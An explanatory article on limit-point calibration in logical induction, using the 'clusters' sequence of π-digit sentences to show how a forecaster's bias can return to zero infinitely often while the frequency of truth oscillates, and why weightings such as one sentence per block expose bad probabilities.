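# Limit-point calibration: being right infinitely often when the frequency of truth oscillates

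## Probabilities for statements not yet proved, and how they are checked

A forecaster is usually called calibrated if, among the statements given probability p, the share that turn out true approaches p as the number of such statements grows. For some sequences of statements, however, that share oscillates forever and has no limit. Limit-point calibration is a weaker condition that still makes sense in such cases. It requires the forecaster's average error to come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but the error need not converge to zero.

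Limit-point calibration comes from logical induction, a theory about probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016).

### Calibration in a small record

Suppose a weather forecaster has issued 45 forecasts of rain and has used only three different probabilities.

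| Stated probability of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 80% |

The rows for 10% and 80% match exactly. The 50% row is off by one day, but ten forecasts are far too few to tell miscalibration from chance, which is why the definition uses a record that keeps growing. Across all the rows together, the stated probabilities add up to 19 rainy days and 20 came, so the average of stated probability minus outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) is −1/45, or about −0.02.

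A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. One who said 44% on every one of these days would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have distinguished rainy days from dry ones. Calibration still matters, because a source whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is not much use. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for calibration back at least to Pascal.

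### Limits and limit points

"Approaches", "settles" and "comes back infinitely often" have exact meanings, and one short sequence is enough to show them:

0.8, 0.2, 0.71, 0.29, 0.701, 0.299, 0.7001, 0.2999, …

Every other term, starting with the first, gives the sequence 0.8, 0.71, 0.701 and so on. This sequence has the limit 0.7 because, for any positive distance, however small, all its terms from some point onward lie within that distance of 0.7. The whole sequence has no limit, because it keeps alternating between values near 0.7 and values near 0.3. Instead, it has 0.7 and 0.3 as limit points, which are values that a sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, even if it moves away in between.

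The largest limit point, here 0.7, is the upper limit, and the smallest, 0.3, is the lower limit. Terms may lie above the upper limit, as half of them do here, but only finitely many lie above any fixed number larger than it. For instance, only 0.8 and 0.71 exceed 0.702. A bounded sequence converges exactly when its upper and lower limits are equal. Here 0.5 is not a limit point, even though the sequence crosses it at every step and each successive pair averages exactly 0.5.

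Average errors always lie between −1 and 1, so any sequence of them has at least one limit point. Requiring a limit point at a value chosen in advance, such as zero, does constrain the sequence, but much less than requiring convergence to that value, because the sequence can still be far from it nearly all the time.

### Doubt about facts that are already fixed

Someone may know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure of its output. If the program's input came from a coin toss they did not see, they can only find out by looking at the coin. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can settle the question by doing the calculation, without observing anything new. Uncertainty that calculation or proof alone could remove is called logical uncertainty.

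Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts, even those not yet proved. It requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that reasoners whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this into a puzzle, which the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes. To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

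Common sense suggests giving "this remote digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% without computing the digit. There is good evidence for that number. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted digits and short strings of digits in the first 22.4 trillion decimals and found every frequency consistent with an even spread. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, read 314 trillion digits as the coordinates of about 22.4 trillion points in a square and estimated π from the share of points inside a quarter circle. Their estimate, 3.14159313, was 1.4 standard errors from the true value, which would be an unremarkable error for random points.

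Mathematicians suspect that π is normal in base ten, meaning that every block of k digits occurs with long-run frequency 1 in 10ᵏ, but they have not proved it. The digits go on forever without repeating, but this does not imply normality. Eurasia Review's *Pi*, from December 2026, gives the example of the decimal 0.10100100010000…, which never repeats either and contains no 7.

The 10% reflects what a reasoner can work out with an amount of computation worth doing, not a property of the digit, which either is a 7 or is not. If someone found a quick way to predict remote digits, 10% would stop being reasonable. Once someone has computed the digit, the right probability is 0 or 1.

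Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement with much evidence but no proof. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof on November 20, 2026, written with the AI model Claude in a proof-checking language, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The hypothesis was just as true in 2016, but without a proof, a careful reasoner then had good grounds for giving it a probability below 1.

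### Theorems, prices and traders

If a limited reasoner can't fully satisfy the laws of probability, we need another way to tell good probabilities from bad ones. Logical induction uses a market to do this.

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs, and the reasoner's task is to predict what will be added, well before it is.

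On each day n, the reasoner assigns every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which is also the price in dollars of a share in φ. A share is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy a share from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 75 cents on day n.

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes the prices through day n and returns an order, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 shares of ψ". With φ at 40 cents and ψ at 30 cents, this order costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. Counting both shares and cash, every order is worth zero at that day's prices. A trader gains when later proofs or prices raise the value of its holdings.

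What are the holdings worth while both sentences are still open? That depends on which of them are true:

| φ | ψ | Net worth of the trader, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.40 |
| true | false | 2.40 |
| false | true | −2.60 |
| false | false | −0.60 |

Each row stands for a group of possible *worlds*, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. At the start all four rows are plausible, and the trader's *plausible net worth* runs from −2.60 to 2.40. If the deductive process then proves φ, it rules out the two lower rows, and the range shrinks to between 0.40 and 2.40. Calculating the range requires knowing only what has been proved so far, not which world is the real one.

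A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. This means there is a fixed limit on the trader's plausible losses but no limit on its plausible gains.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 every day and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process proves the sentence on day 101. Until then, a world in which 1+1 is not 2 is still plausible, and in that world the trader has lost 50 dollars by day 100, its largest possible loss. From day 101 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so after n days the trader has paid n/2 dollars for shares worth n dollars. Its profit is 500 dollars on day 1,000 and grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

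The lower bound on the trader's plausible value matters as much as the lack of an upper bound. Suppose the trader had bought, at the same price, shares in a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. A world in which the sentence is false would have stayed plausible forever, so the worst plausible value would have fallen by 50 cents a day, and the trader would not have exploited the market. A trader can still profit from a combination of undecidable sentences. If the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ, a trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays 5 dollars for shares worth at least 10 dollars in every world that remains plausible.

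A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be written down in time polynomial in n. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarizes the criterion as requiring that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

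The idea comes from the "Dutch book" arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by arguing that a clever bookmaker can make anyone who breaks them lose money. In de Finetti's version, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so the bettor is safe only if they know every logical fact. Logical induction keeps the bookmaker but limits its computing time. It then requires the reasoner to notice patterns, because if some polynomial-time method picks out sentences that the market keeps underpricing, a trader can use that method to keep making money.

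### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

The definition of a trader also requires the size of each order to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price never produces a sudden jump in the order. A self-referring sentence shows why this restriction is needed.

Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Such sentences exist because arithmetic can refer to computations, including the computation of the market's prices. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are underpriced; otherwise, χ is false and they are overpriced. A trader allowed to change its order abruptly as the price changes would buy one share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every other price. This trader would have a profitable trade at every price, so the market could not set a price that guards against it.

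A continuous trader cannot do this. For example, it might buy a full share at any price up to 49 cents, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order linearly in between, so that it trades nothing at 50 cents. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price between them at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limited precision, meaning that the trader sees the prices, but a small enough shift in them makes practically no difference to its behavior.

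With this restriction, the criterion can be met. For every deductive process there is a logical inductor whose prices an algorithm can compute. The polynomial time limit applies to the traders, not the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

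### Testing the nth sentence on day n

Any test of a reasoner's probabilities has to specify when to read them, because probabilities read late don't show whether the reasoner can anticipate proofs. For example, a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. In the limit it would assign 1 to all theorems and 0 to everything else, without having predicted any theorem before it was proved.

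The convention in logical induction is to fix a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and test the probability Pₙ(φₙ) that the reasoner assigns to the nth sentence on day n. Writing down φₙ must take only polynomial time in n, but proving or refuting it may take far longer.

The choice of the diagonal is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters little. One can split a sequence into its even-numbered and odd-numbered members and test each half on its own diagonal, which covers two sentences a day instead of one. The same method works for any polynomial speed-up, so a theorem that holds on the diagonal for every such sequence also holds for these faster schedules.

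The convention changes the example of π slightly. A computer can find the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so by day n an efficient trader can compute whether that digit is a 7, and a logical inductor's price for the sentence saying so has to end up near 0 or 1. For 10% to remain the right answer, the digits have to lie much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n,n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7" is short and quick to write for every n, but no known method comes close to deciding it by day n. If these digits are unpredictable to efficient methods, a logical inductor's probabilities on the diagonal converge to 10%.

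### Weightings: choosing which statements to count

A forecaster's record can look fine overall even if the forecaster is too confident in winter and too timid in summer. A proper check of a reasoner therefore covers selections from the sequence as well as the whole. In logical induction, a selection is defined by a *divergent weighting*, which gives each sentence φₙ a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, where the weights must have an infinite sum.

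If all weights are 0 or 1, the weighting picks out a subsequence, which is infinite because the weights have an infinite sum. Weights in between produce a fuzzy subsequence, in which a sentence with weight 0.3 counts three-tenths as much in any average as a sentence with weight 1. The weights may shrink toward zero if they do so slowly enough that their sum is still infinite. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet this condition, but 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to only 1, so later evidence could never outweigh the first few sentences.

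A fair test must select sentences without hindsight, because otherwise one could pick exactly the sentences that turned out false and make any uncertain reasoner look overconfident. The theory therefore uses *generable* weightings. An efficient procedure must compute wₙ from the day number and the market's prices up to day n, and wₙ must vary continuously with those prices. A trader's orders have the same limits, so a trader can use a generable weighting directly, for example by buying wₙ shares of φₙ each day.

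The weight must vary continuously with the price, so the selection has to be fuzzy. Selecting "all sentences priced above 0.5" would make the weight jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The continuous substitute gives weight 0 up to a price of 0.5 and weight 1 from 0.51 upward, with a linear rise in between, so a sentence priced at 0.503 has weight 0.3. Adding a linear fall back to 0 at higher prices selects a band instead, such as prices between 0.79 and 0.81. If infinitely many sentences fall well inside the band, the weighting is divergent, and it plays the same role for a logical inductor as the 80% row of the table does for the weather forecaster.

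The calibration theorems for logical inductors concern averages that use weightings like these. Whether such an average converges also depends on the sentences. If they come in ever-longer blocks that are either all true or all false, the share of true sentences can keep oscillating, however well the reasoner chose its probabilities.

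## When the frequency of truth never settles

A running frequency can oscillate forever even if every truth value is easy to compute. One example is the sequence of statements "the number n begins with the digit 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Of the first 999 statements, 111 are true, or one in nine. The next thousand are all true, so the frequency rises to 56% by n = 1,999, then falls back to one in nine by n = 9,999. It rises and falls in the same way each time the numbers gain a digit. *Examples Concerning Abelian and Cesaro Limits* (2013) gives a sequence with faster-growing blocks. Its nth term is 0 if n is at least k! but less than 2k! for some k, and 1 otherwise, where k! is the product of the numbers from 1 to k. The running average has lower limit 1/2 and upper limit 1.

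This oscillation does not harm a forecaster. The first digit of n is quick to check, so a logical inductor's prices end up near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Its average error converges to zero even though the frequency keeps oscillating. Forecasting becomes difficult when the forecaster also cannot tell which way the frequency will swing next.

### The clusters sequence

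Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a sequence, *clusters*, that has both features. Its sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in block k is true exactly when the Ack(k,k)-th digit of π is even, so all sentences in a block have the same truth value.

The first three blocks are easy to settle. In the most common version of the Ackermann function, Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61. The digits of π at those places after the decimal point are 1, 6 and 5, so block 1 is false, block 2 is true and block 3 is false. The fourth position is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3, far beyond the record calculation of π, which reached 314 trillion digits after nearly 110 days of computing, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Eurasia Review describes a 1996 method that finds a digit of π in base 16 without computing the earlier ones,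 but its inventors used it to reach only the ten-billionth digit.

In this table, the truth values of the last three blocks are assumptions:

| Block | Position of its digit | Sentences | Last day | Truth value | True so far | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 11 | true | 10 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 61 | 100 | 111 | false | 10 | 0.090 |
| 4 | Ack(4,4) | 1,000 | 1,111 | true (assumed) | 1,010 | 0.909 |
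| 5 | Ack(5,5) | 10,000 | 11,111 | true (assumed) | 11,010 | 0.991 |
| 6 | Ack(6,6) | 100,000 | 111,111 | false (assumed) | 11,010 | 0.099 |

When a block ends, it makes up slightly more than nine tenths of all the sentences so far: 10 of 11, 100 of 111, 1,000 of 1,111. The frequency at that point is therefore about 0.9 times the block's truth value plus 0.1 times the frequency at the end of the previous block. The exact frequency is a decimal whose repeating digits represent the blocks from newest to oldest, with 9 for true and 0 for false. After block 6, it is 0.099090099090…, or 11,010/111,111.

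So the frequency of truth at the end of a block is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Consecutive blocks with the same truth value push it closer to 1 or 0. After two true blocks in a row, fewer than 1% of the sentences so far are false, and after three, fewer than 0.1%. If true blocks and false blocks both keep occurring in runs of every length, the frequency has both 0 and 1 as limit points.

A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence in a late block a probability of 50%. On most days, a forecaster who does this looks badly calibrated. By day 11,111 in the table, the forecaster has given 50% to 11,111 sentences, and 99% of them are true. By day 111,111, 90% of all the sentences are false.

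A forecaster who always says 50% looks calibrated to within 5 percentage points on at most about 4.5% of the days in a block. Suppose a false block ends on day N and a true one follows. The number of false sentences, A, then stays fixed while the total grows, so their share on day n is A/n. This share lies between 45% and 55% from day A/0.55 to day A/0.45, which is about 0.404 × A days. Since A is between 0.9N and N, and the new block lasts about 9N days, the forecaster looks calibrated for between 4.0% and 4.5% of the block. The same holds when a true block ends and a false one follows. If the new block has the same truth value as the last, the frequency of truth starts near 0 or 1 and moves even closer, so the forecaster never looks calibrated during that block.

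In the example, the forecaster looks calibrated on 1 day in block 2, 4 in block 3, 41 in block 4, none in block 5 and 4,448 in block 6. That makes 4,494 of 111,111 days, or 4%. If the blocks behave like tosses of a fair coin, only half of them on average differ from the one before, and the forecaster can be expected to look calibrated on about 2.1% of the days in a late block.

### How fast the blocks have to grow

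When each block is ten times as long as the last, the frequency swings widely, but it can also fail to settle when the blocks grow much more slowly. To find which growth rates let it settle, we can treat the blocks' truth values as independent tosses of a fair coin. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the tenfold case in this form, counting the kth coin 10ᵏ⁻¹ times and hiding its result until the block is over.

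Treating the digits of π as fair coin flips is a modelling assumption, and even a proof that π is normal would not justify it. Normality concerns frequencies among all the digits, and the positions Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2), Ack(3,3), … are so sparse that every digit there could be even without affecting those frequencies.

Let sₖ be block k's share of all the sentences up to its end, and let tₖ be its truth value, 1 or 0. The frequency Fₖ at the end of the block is then

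Fₖ = sₖ tₖ + (1 − sₖ) Fₖ₋₁.

If the squares of the shares have a finite sum, Fₖ converges to 1/2 with probability 1. To prove this, let Bₖ be the number of sentences up to the end of block k, and let aₖ be the size of block k times (tₖ − 1/2). Then aₖ/Bₖ = sₖ(tₖ − 1/2). These terms are independent, with mean zero and variance sₖ²/4. Their variances have a finite sum, so by a theorem of Kolmogorov the series of terms aₖ/Bₖ converges with probability 1. Since Bₖ increases to infinity, Kronecker's lemma then implies that (a₁ + … + aₖ)/Bₖ, which equals Fₖ − 1/2, goes to zero. Between block ends, the frequency moves steadily from Fₖ₋₁ to Fₖ, so it converges to 1/2 too.

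| Size of block k | Its share of the total | Sum of squared shares | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1/k | π²/6, about 1.64 | converges to 1/2 |
| k | 2/(k+1) | about 2.58 | converges to 1/2 |
| 2ᵏ⁻¹ | just over 1/2 | infinite | has no limit |
| 10ᵏ⁻¹ | just over 9/10 | infinite | has no limit |

If the block sizes grow like any fixed power kᵈ, the kth block makes up roughly (d+1)/k of the total length so far. The squares of these shares have a finite sum, so the frequency converges.

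The test is sufficient but not necessary. Blocks of size about e^√k have shares near 1/(2√k), whose squares have an infinite sum, but the frequency still converges because the probability of any fixed deviation from 1/2 falls fast enough from block to block. *Laws of large numbers for weighted sums of independent random variables* (Avena and da Costa, 2020) gives conditions for convergence with arbitrary weights when the variables satisfy mild concentration conditions.

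A stricter test, which *A general strong law of large numbers for additive arithmetic functions* (2009) credits to Jamison, Orey and Pruitt, covers variables that behave much more wildly than coins. In terms of blocks, it requires the number of blocks with a share of at least 1/t to grow no faster than in proportion to t. The weighted average converges to the mean for every independent, identically distributed sequence with a finite mean exactly when this condition holds. Polynomial block sizes meet it, but geometric ones don't, because infinitely many blocks have a share above some fixed positive number.

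A simpler proof that geometric growth prevents convergence doesn't need coins. Each block changes the frequency by sₖ(tₖ − Fₖ₋₁). If the frequency converged, these changes would shrink to zero. The shares sₖ don't shrink to zero, so tₖ − Fₖ₋₁ would have to. Since tₖ is always 0 or 1, all blocks from some point on would then have the same truth value. The frequency of truth in the clusters sequence therefore has no limit as long as infinitely many of the chosen digits are even and infinitely many are odd, which is a far weaker assumption than fair coins.

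The same equation applies to any sequence of 0s and 1s if its runs serve as the blocks. A limit strictly between 0 and 1 can exist only if each successive run's share of the total so far shrinks to zero. *A theory of integration for Cesàro limits* (2021) uses this approach to study when such limits exist and includes a result on which run lengths allow one.

The oscillation is harder to see when the blocks grow slowly. If each block is only 1% larger than the one before, the frequency at the end of a block is typically within 3 or 4 points of 50%. Raising it from 50% to above 90% takes 162 true blocks in a row, and the probability that any given 162 blocks are all true is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁸. With fair coins, such runs still occur infinitely often, so the frequency has the same limit points as in the clusters sequence, which are all the numbers from 0 to 1.

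A block's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so a different weighting can stop the oscillation. If sentence n gets weight 1/n, each late block of the clusters sequence has a total weight of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so the late blocks count about equally. With fair coins, the weighted frequency then converges to 1/2. But this weighting fails on blocks that grow like 10 to the power 10ᵏ, where the newest block again holds about nine tenths of the weight. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor raise the same objection to forecasting methods that give later losses less weight. The objection applies to every divergent weighting, because the total weight is infinite and one can always make the next block long enough to dominate.

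A weighting can also reveal an oscillation that doesn't appear in the overall frequency. Suppose each odd-numbered day has a sentence from the clusters sequence and the next day has its negation. Exactly one sentence in each pair is true, so the overall frequency converges to 1/2. A weighting that selects only the odd days recovers the clusters sequence, whose frequency of truth oscillates.

### The limit points of a running average form an interval

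A reasoner's *bias* over the first n statements is the weighted average of stated probability minus truth value. With equal weights, it is the average stated probability minus the running frequency of truth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's bias has 0 as a limit point under every generable divergent weighting, for any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient algorithm can list. This property is called recurring unbiasedness. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) contrasts it with a second theorem about logical inductors, where the bias converges to 0 but only under a condition on feedback.

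What does it mean for a bias to have 0 as a limit point? The sequence 0.8, 0.2, 0.71, 0.29, … has 0.7 and 0.3 as limit points and nothing in between. A bias cannot behave like that, because its steps become smaller and smaller. When statement n arrives with error eₙ and weight wₙ, the bias moves by

(wₙ/Wₙ) × (eₙ − previous bias),

where Wₙ is the total weight so far. The error and the previous bias both lie between −1 and 1, and wₙ is at most 1, so the step is at most 2/Wₙ. In a divergent weighting Wₙ grows without limit, so the steps shrink to zero.

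Let c be any number strictly between the lower and upper limits of the bias. The bias is below c infinitely often and above c infinitely often, so it crosses c infinitely often. The values just before and after each crossing lie within one step of c. Since the steps shrink to zero, the bias comes arbitrarily close to c infinitely often, so c is a limit point. The lower and upper limits are also limit points, so the limit points fill the interval between them. *Characterisation of sets of limit measures after iteration of a cellular automaton* (2013) notes a counterpart for running averages of probability measures, whose limit points form a connected set, meaning one that does not split into separate pieces.

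So 0 is a limit point of the bias exactly when the bias's lower limit is at most 0 and its upper limit is at least 0. This condition excludes only a bias that eventually stays above a fixed positive number or below a fixed negative number. For the steady 50% forecaster on fair-coin clusters, the limit points run from −1/2 to 1/2.

The argument depends on checking the frequency every day. If we check it only at the ends of blocks, it jumps between values below 0.1 and values above 0.9, and no value in between is a limit point. The frequency reaches the middle values only within blocks, on the few days when it passes through them.

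### A bias that vanishes on clusters requires prediction

A good enough reasoner can do better than this and bring its bias on clusters to zero, but only by predicting the digits.

Let β be the bias at the end of a block and β′ the bias at the end of the block before, both with equal weights. The average error within the block alone is the total error at its end minus the total error at its start, divided by the block's size. Since the block holds more than nine tenths of the sentences so far, the size of this average error is at most

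(10/9) × |β| + (1/9) × |β′|.

If the bias stays within 0.4 of zero from some day on, the average error in every later block is therefore at most 0.49. The average price is then above 50% in every later true block and below 50% in every later false one. So a bias that stays within these bounds is enough to show that the reasoner has predicted the late blocks, even if the bias never vanishes.

If the bias converges to zero, the average price in each block has to approach the block's truth value. Errors within a block can't cancel, because no price is too high in a true block and none is too low in a false block. So nearly all the prices in a late block must be close to the truth.

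The reasoner also cannot wait for the digit to become known halfway through the block. *A Characterization of Cesaro Convergence* (2020) proves that the running average of a bounded sequence converges to a value exactly when, for every α above 1, the sequence's averages over the windows from αᵏ to αᵏ⁺¹ converge to that value. Taking α close to 1 makes the windows as narrow as we like relative to the days already past. For the errors on clusters, this means the prices have to become accurate within the first 1% of each late block, and even within the first 0.1%.

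With fair coins that stay hidden until their block is over, no method can achieve this. The reasoner's average price over a block depends only on earlier coins, so it has at least an even chance of being on the wrong side of 50% or exactly at 50%. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Each time, the average error in the block is at least 1/2, so by the inequality above, the bias is at least 9/22 (about 0.41) away from zero at the start or the end of the block. No forecaster can therefore keep its bias within 0.4, including the one that always forecasts 50%, which gives the best available probabilities in this setting.

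A logical inductor is in the same position if the digits are hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues show that its prices for the cluster sentences then converge to 50%. Its bias approaches that of the steady 50% forecaster and oscillates with the frequency of truth. Requiring the bias to converge to zero is therefore too strict for such sequences, because a reasoner that gave the right probabilities would fail.

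### Why conditional probabilities are not the remedy

The swings arise because the sentences in a block are perfectly correlated. A natural correction is to judge the reasoner's conditional probabilities, meaning the probability it gives each sentence given the outcomes of all the earlier ones. The first sentence of a late block would still get 50%, but every later sentence in the block would get 0% or 100%, because its truth value matches that of the first. If the reasoner treated each of the six blocks in the table as a coin flip, it would make six conditional forecasts of 50% and 111,105 that were certain and correct. With more blocks, the frequency of truth among the 50% forecasts would settle at 1/2.

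Garrabrant and colleagues decide against this remedy, mainly because the probability people need is almost always the ordinary, unconditional one. Sequences are only a means of checking it. For example, the claim that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to one sequence that varies the input and to another that varies the output, and results about those sequences help to show that the price of the single claim is reasonable. Someone who has to act on a clusters sentence in the middle of block 5 doesn't know the outcomes of the earlier sentences in the block, so they can't use a probability conditional on those outcomes.

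In principle, one could compute the ordinary probability of the nth sentence from well-calibrated conditional probabilities by multiplying the probability of each possible history by the conditional probability given that history, and adding up the products. But a history is a combination of truth values for the first n − 1 sentences, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories. For the 31st sentence there are more than a billion, and an error of one billionth in each product could add up to more than 1.

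The conditional probabilities themselves may also be unreliable. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If a sequence is unpredictable, the price of every complete history goes to zero, so a tiny error in either price can change the ratio greatly. On an early day, a logical inductor might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 1.

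These computational objections are weaker for clusters than for most sequences. Only 64 histories of the first six blocks fit the block structure, and each would have a probability of 1/64 if the coins were fair. If each sentence had its own fair coin, any history of 30 sentences would have a probability below one in a billion. A general theory has to handle such sequences too.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. The same holds for conditioning on a list that grows by one sentence a day, if an efficient algorithm can generate the list. The true outcomes of the clusters sentences do not form such a list if the digits are hard to predict, so the theorem does not cover the conditional record described above. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the ordinary probabilities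 and look for restrictions on the sequence or the weighting that make the bias converge.

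## Does the limit-point condition rule out bad probabilities?

A reasoner who gives 50% to every clusters sentence meets the limit-point condition. With equal weights, so does one who gives 90% to every clusters sentence. The second reasoner's bias is 0.9 minus the running frequency of truth, which crosses 0.9 each time the truth value changes from one block to the next. The bias therefore returns to zero infinitely often, as long as infinitely many of the chosen digits are even and infinitely many are odd. In the six-block example (false, true, false, true, true, false), the bias is exactly zero on day 10, when 9 of 10 sentences are true, and again on day 1,010, when 909 of 1,010 are.

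If the blocks behave like tosses of a fair coin, 90% is a bad probability. Anyone who buys at that price pays 90 cents for each share, which is worth 50 cents on average. Its expected squared error is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

### How little the unweighted test excludes

The bad forecaster even looks calibrated more often than the good one. In the example, the running frequency is within 5 percentage points of 90% on 1,352 of the first 11,111 days, and within 5 points of 50% on only 46. With fair coins, the frequency is in those two ranges on an average of about 12% and 2% of the days in a late block. The frequency moves quickly through the middle values and slows down near 90%, so it stays within 5 points of 90% for roughly the last 40% of every true block that follows a false one.

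With fair coins, the unweighted test on clusters excludes no forecaster, because the running frequency has both 0 and 1 as limit points. When the frequency is close to 1, the bias cannot be far above 0, and when it is close to 0, the bias cannot be far below 0. So 0 is a limit point of the bias whatever the prices were.

A similar argument shows that, for any forecaster, including one who learns from past outcomes, every finite history of 0s and 1s has a continuation that brings the bias as close to zero as we like. Let S be the sum of stated probability minus outcome over the n outcomes so far, so the bias is S/n. If S is positive, we append a long run of 1s, each of which adds an error between −1 and 0. Either S drops to zero or just below, where the bias is smaller than 1/n, or S stays positive without growing, and S/n shrinks to zero. If S is negative, the same argument works with a long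 run of 0s.

Topologists call a property of infinite sequences typical if it holds on an intersection of countably many open dense sets. A set is open if some finite part of each sequence in the set guarantees membership, and dense if every finite history has a continuation in the set. For each m, the sequences whose bias comes within 1/m of zero on some day after day m form an open dense set. For a sequence in all of these sets, 0 is a limit point of the bias. Every forecaster therefore passes the unweighted test on typical sequences.

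Topologically typical sequences can be improbable. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether each sentence is true, the frequency of truth converges to 1/2 with probability 1, and the bias of the 90% forecaster converges to 0.4. The topologically typical sequences, whose frequency of truth swings between 0 and 1 forever, have probability zero under those tosses. The topological result shows that the unweighted test is weak on these sequences, but it doesn't show that a forecaster will often encounter them.

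Comparing total losses instead of biases doesn't help rule out bad probabilities on clusters. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe a "gambler" who is always certain of heads. The gambler's expected squared error is twice that of the steady 50% forecaster, but the gambler's total loss is lower about half the time, because each new block is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. The 90% forecaster benefits in the same way, and its average squared error is below 0.09 at the end of every true block.

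### One sentence from each block

The theorem on recurring unbiasedness is much stronger than the unweighted test, because it covers every generable divergent weighting. A simple one shows that the 90% forecaster's probabilities are bad. It gives weight 1 to the first sentence of each block, on days 1, 2, 12, 112, 1,112 and so on, and weight 0 to the rest. It is generable because a short program can list these days, and divergent because there are infinitely many of them.

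Each digit of π now counts once, however long its block is. If the parities behave like independent fair coins, the weighted frequency of truth converges to 1/2 and the 90% forecaster's bias converges to 0.4. Zero is then not a limit point, so the forecaster fails. The six-block example shows the difference:

| After block | Truth value | 90% forecaster, all sentences | 90% forecaster, first sentences only | 50% forecaster, first sentences only |
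|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | true | −0.009 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 3 | false | 0.810 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 4 | true (assumed) | −0.009 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | true (assumed) | −0.091 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 6 | false (assumed) | 0.801 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Nobody has proved that the parities of these digits behave like fair coins. To rule out the 90% forecaster, it would be enough to prove that the share of even digits among those chosen eventually stays below some number smaller than 0.9, but mathematicians cannot prove that either.

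A forecaster could easily satisfy a single weighting. If it gives 90% in odd-numbered blocks and 10% in even-numbered ones, the errors cancel and the bias on first sentences converges to zero. Under a weighting that selects only the odd-numbered blocks, the bias is 0.4 again. If the forecaster switches between 90% and 10% on a schedule too complicated to compute, a weighting can depend on the prices instead and select first sentences priced above 80%, with the usual linear rise at the threshold.

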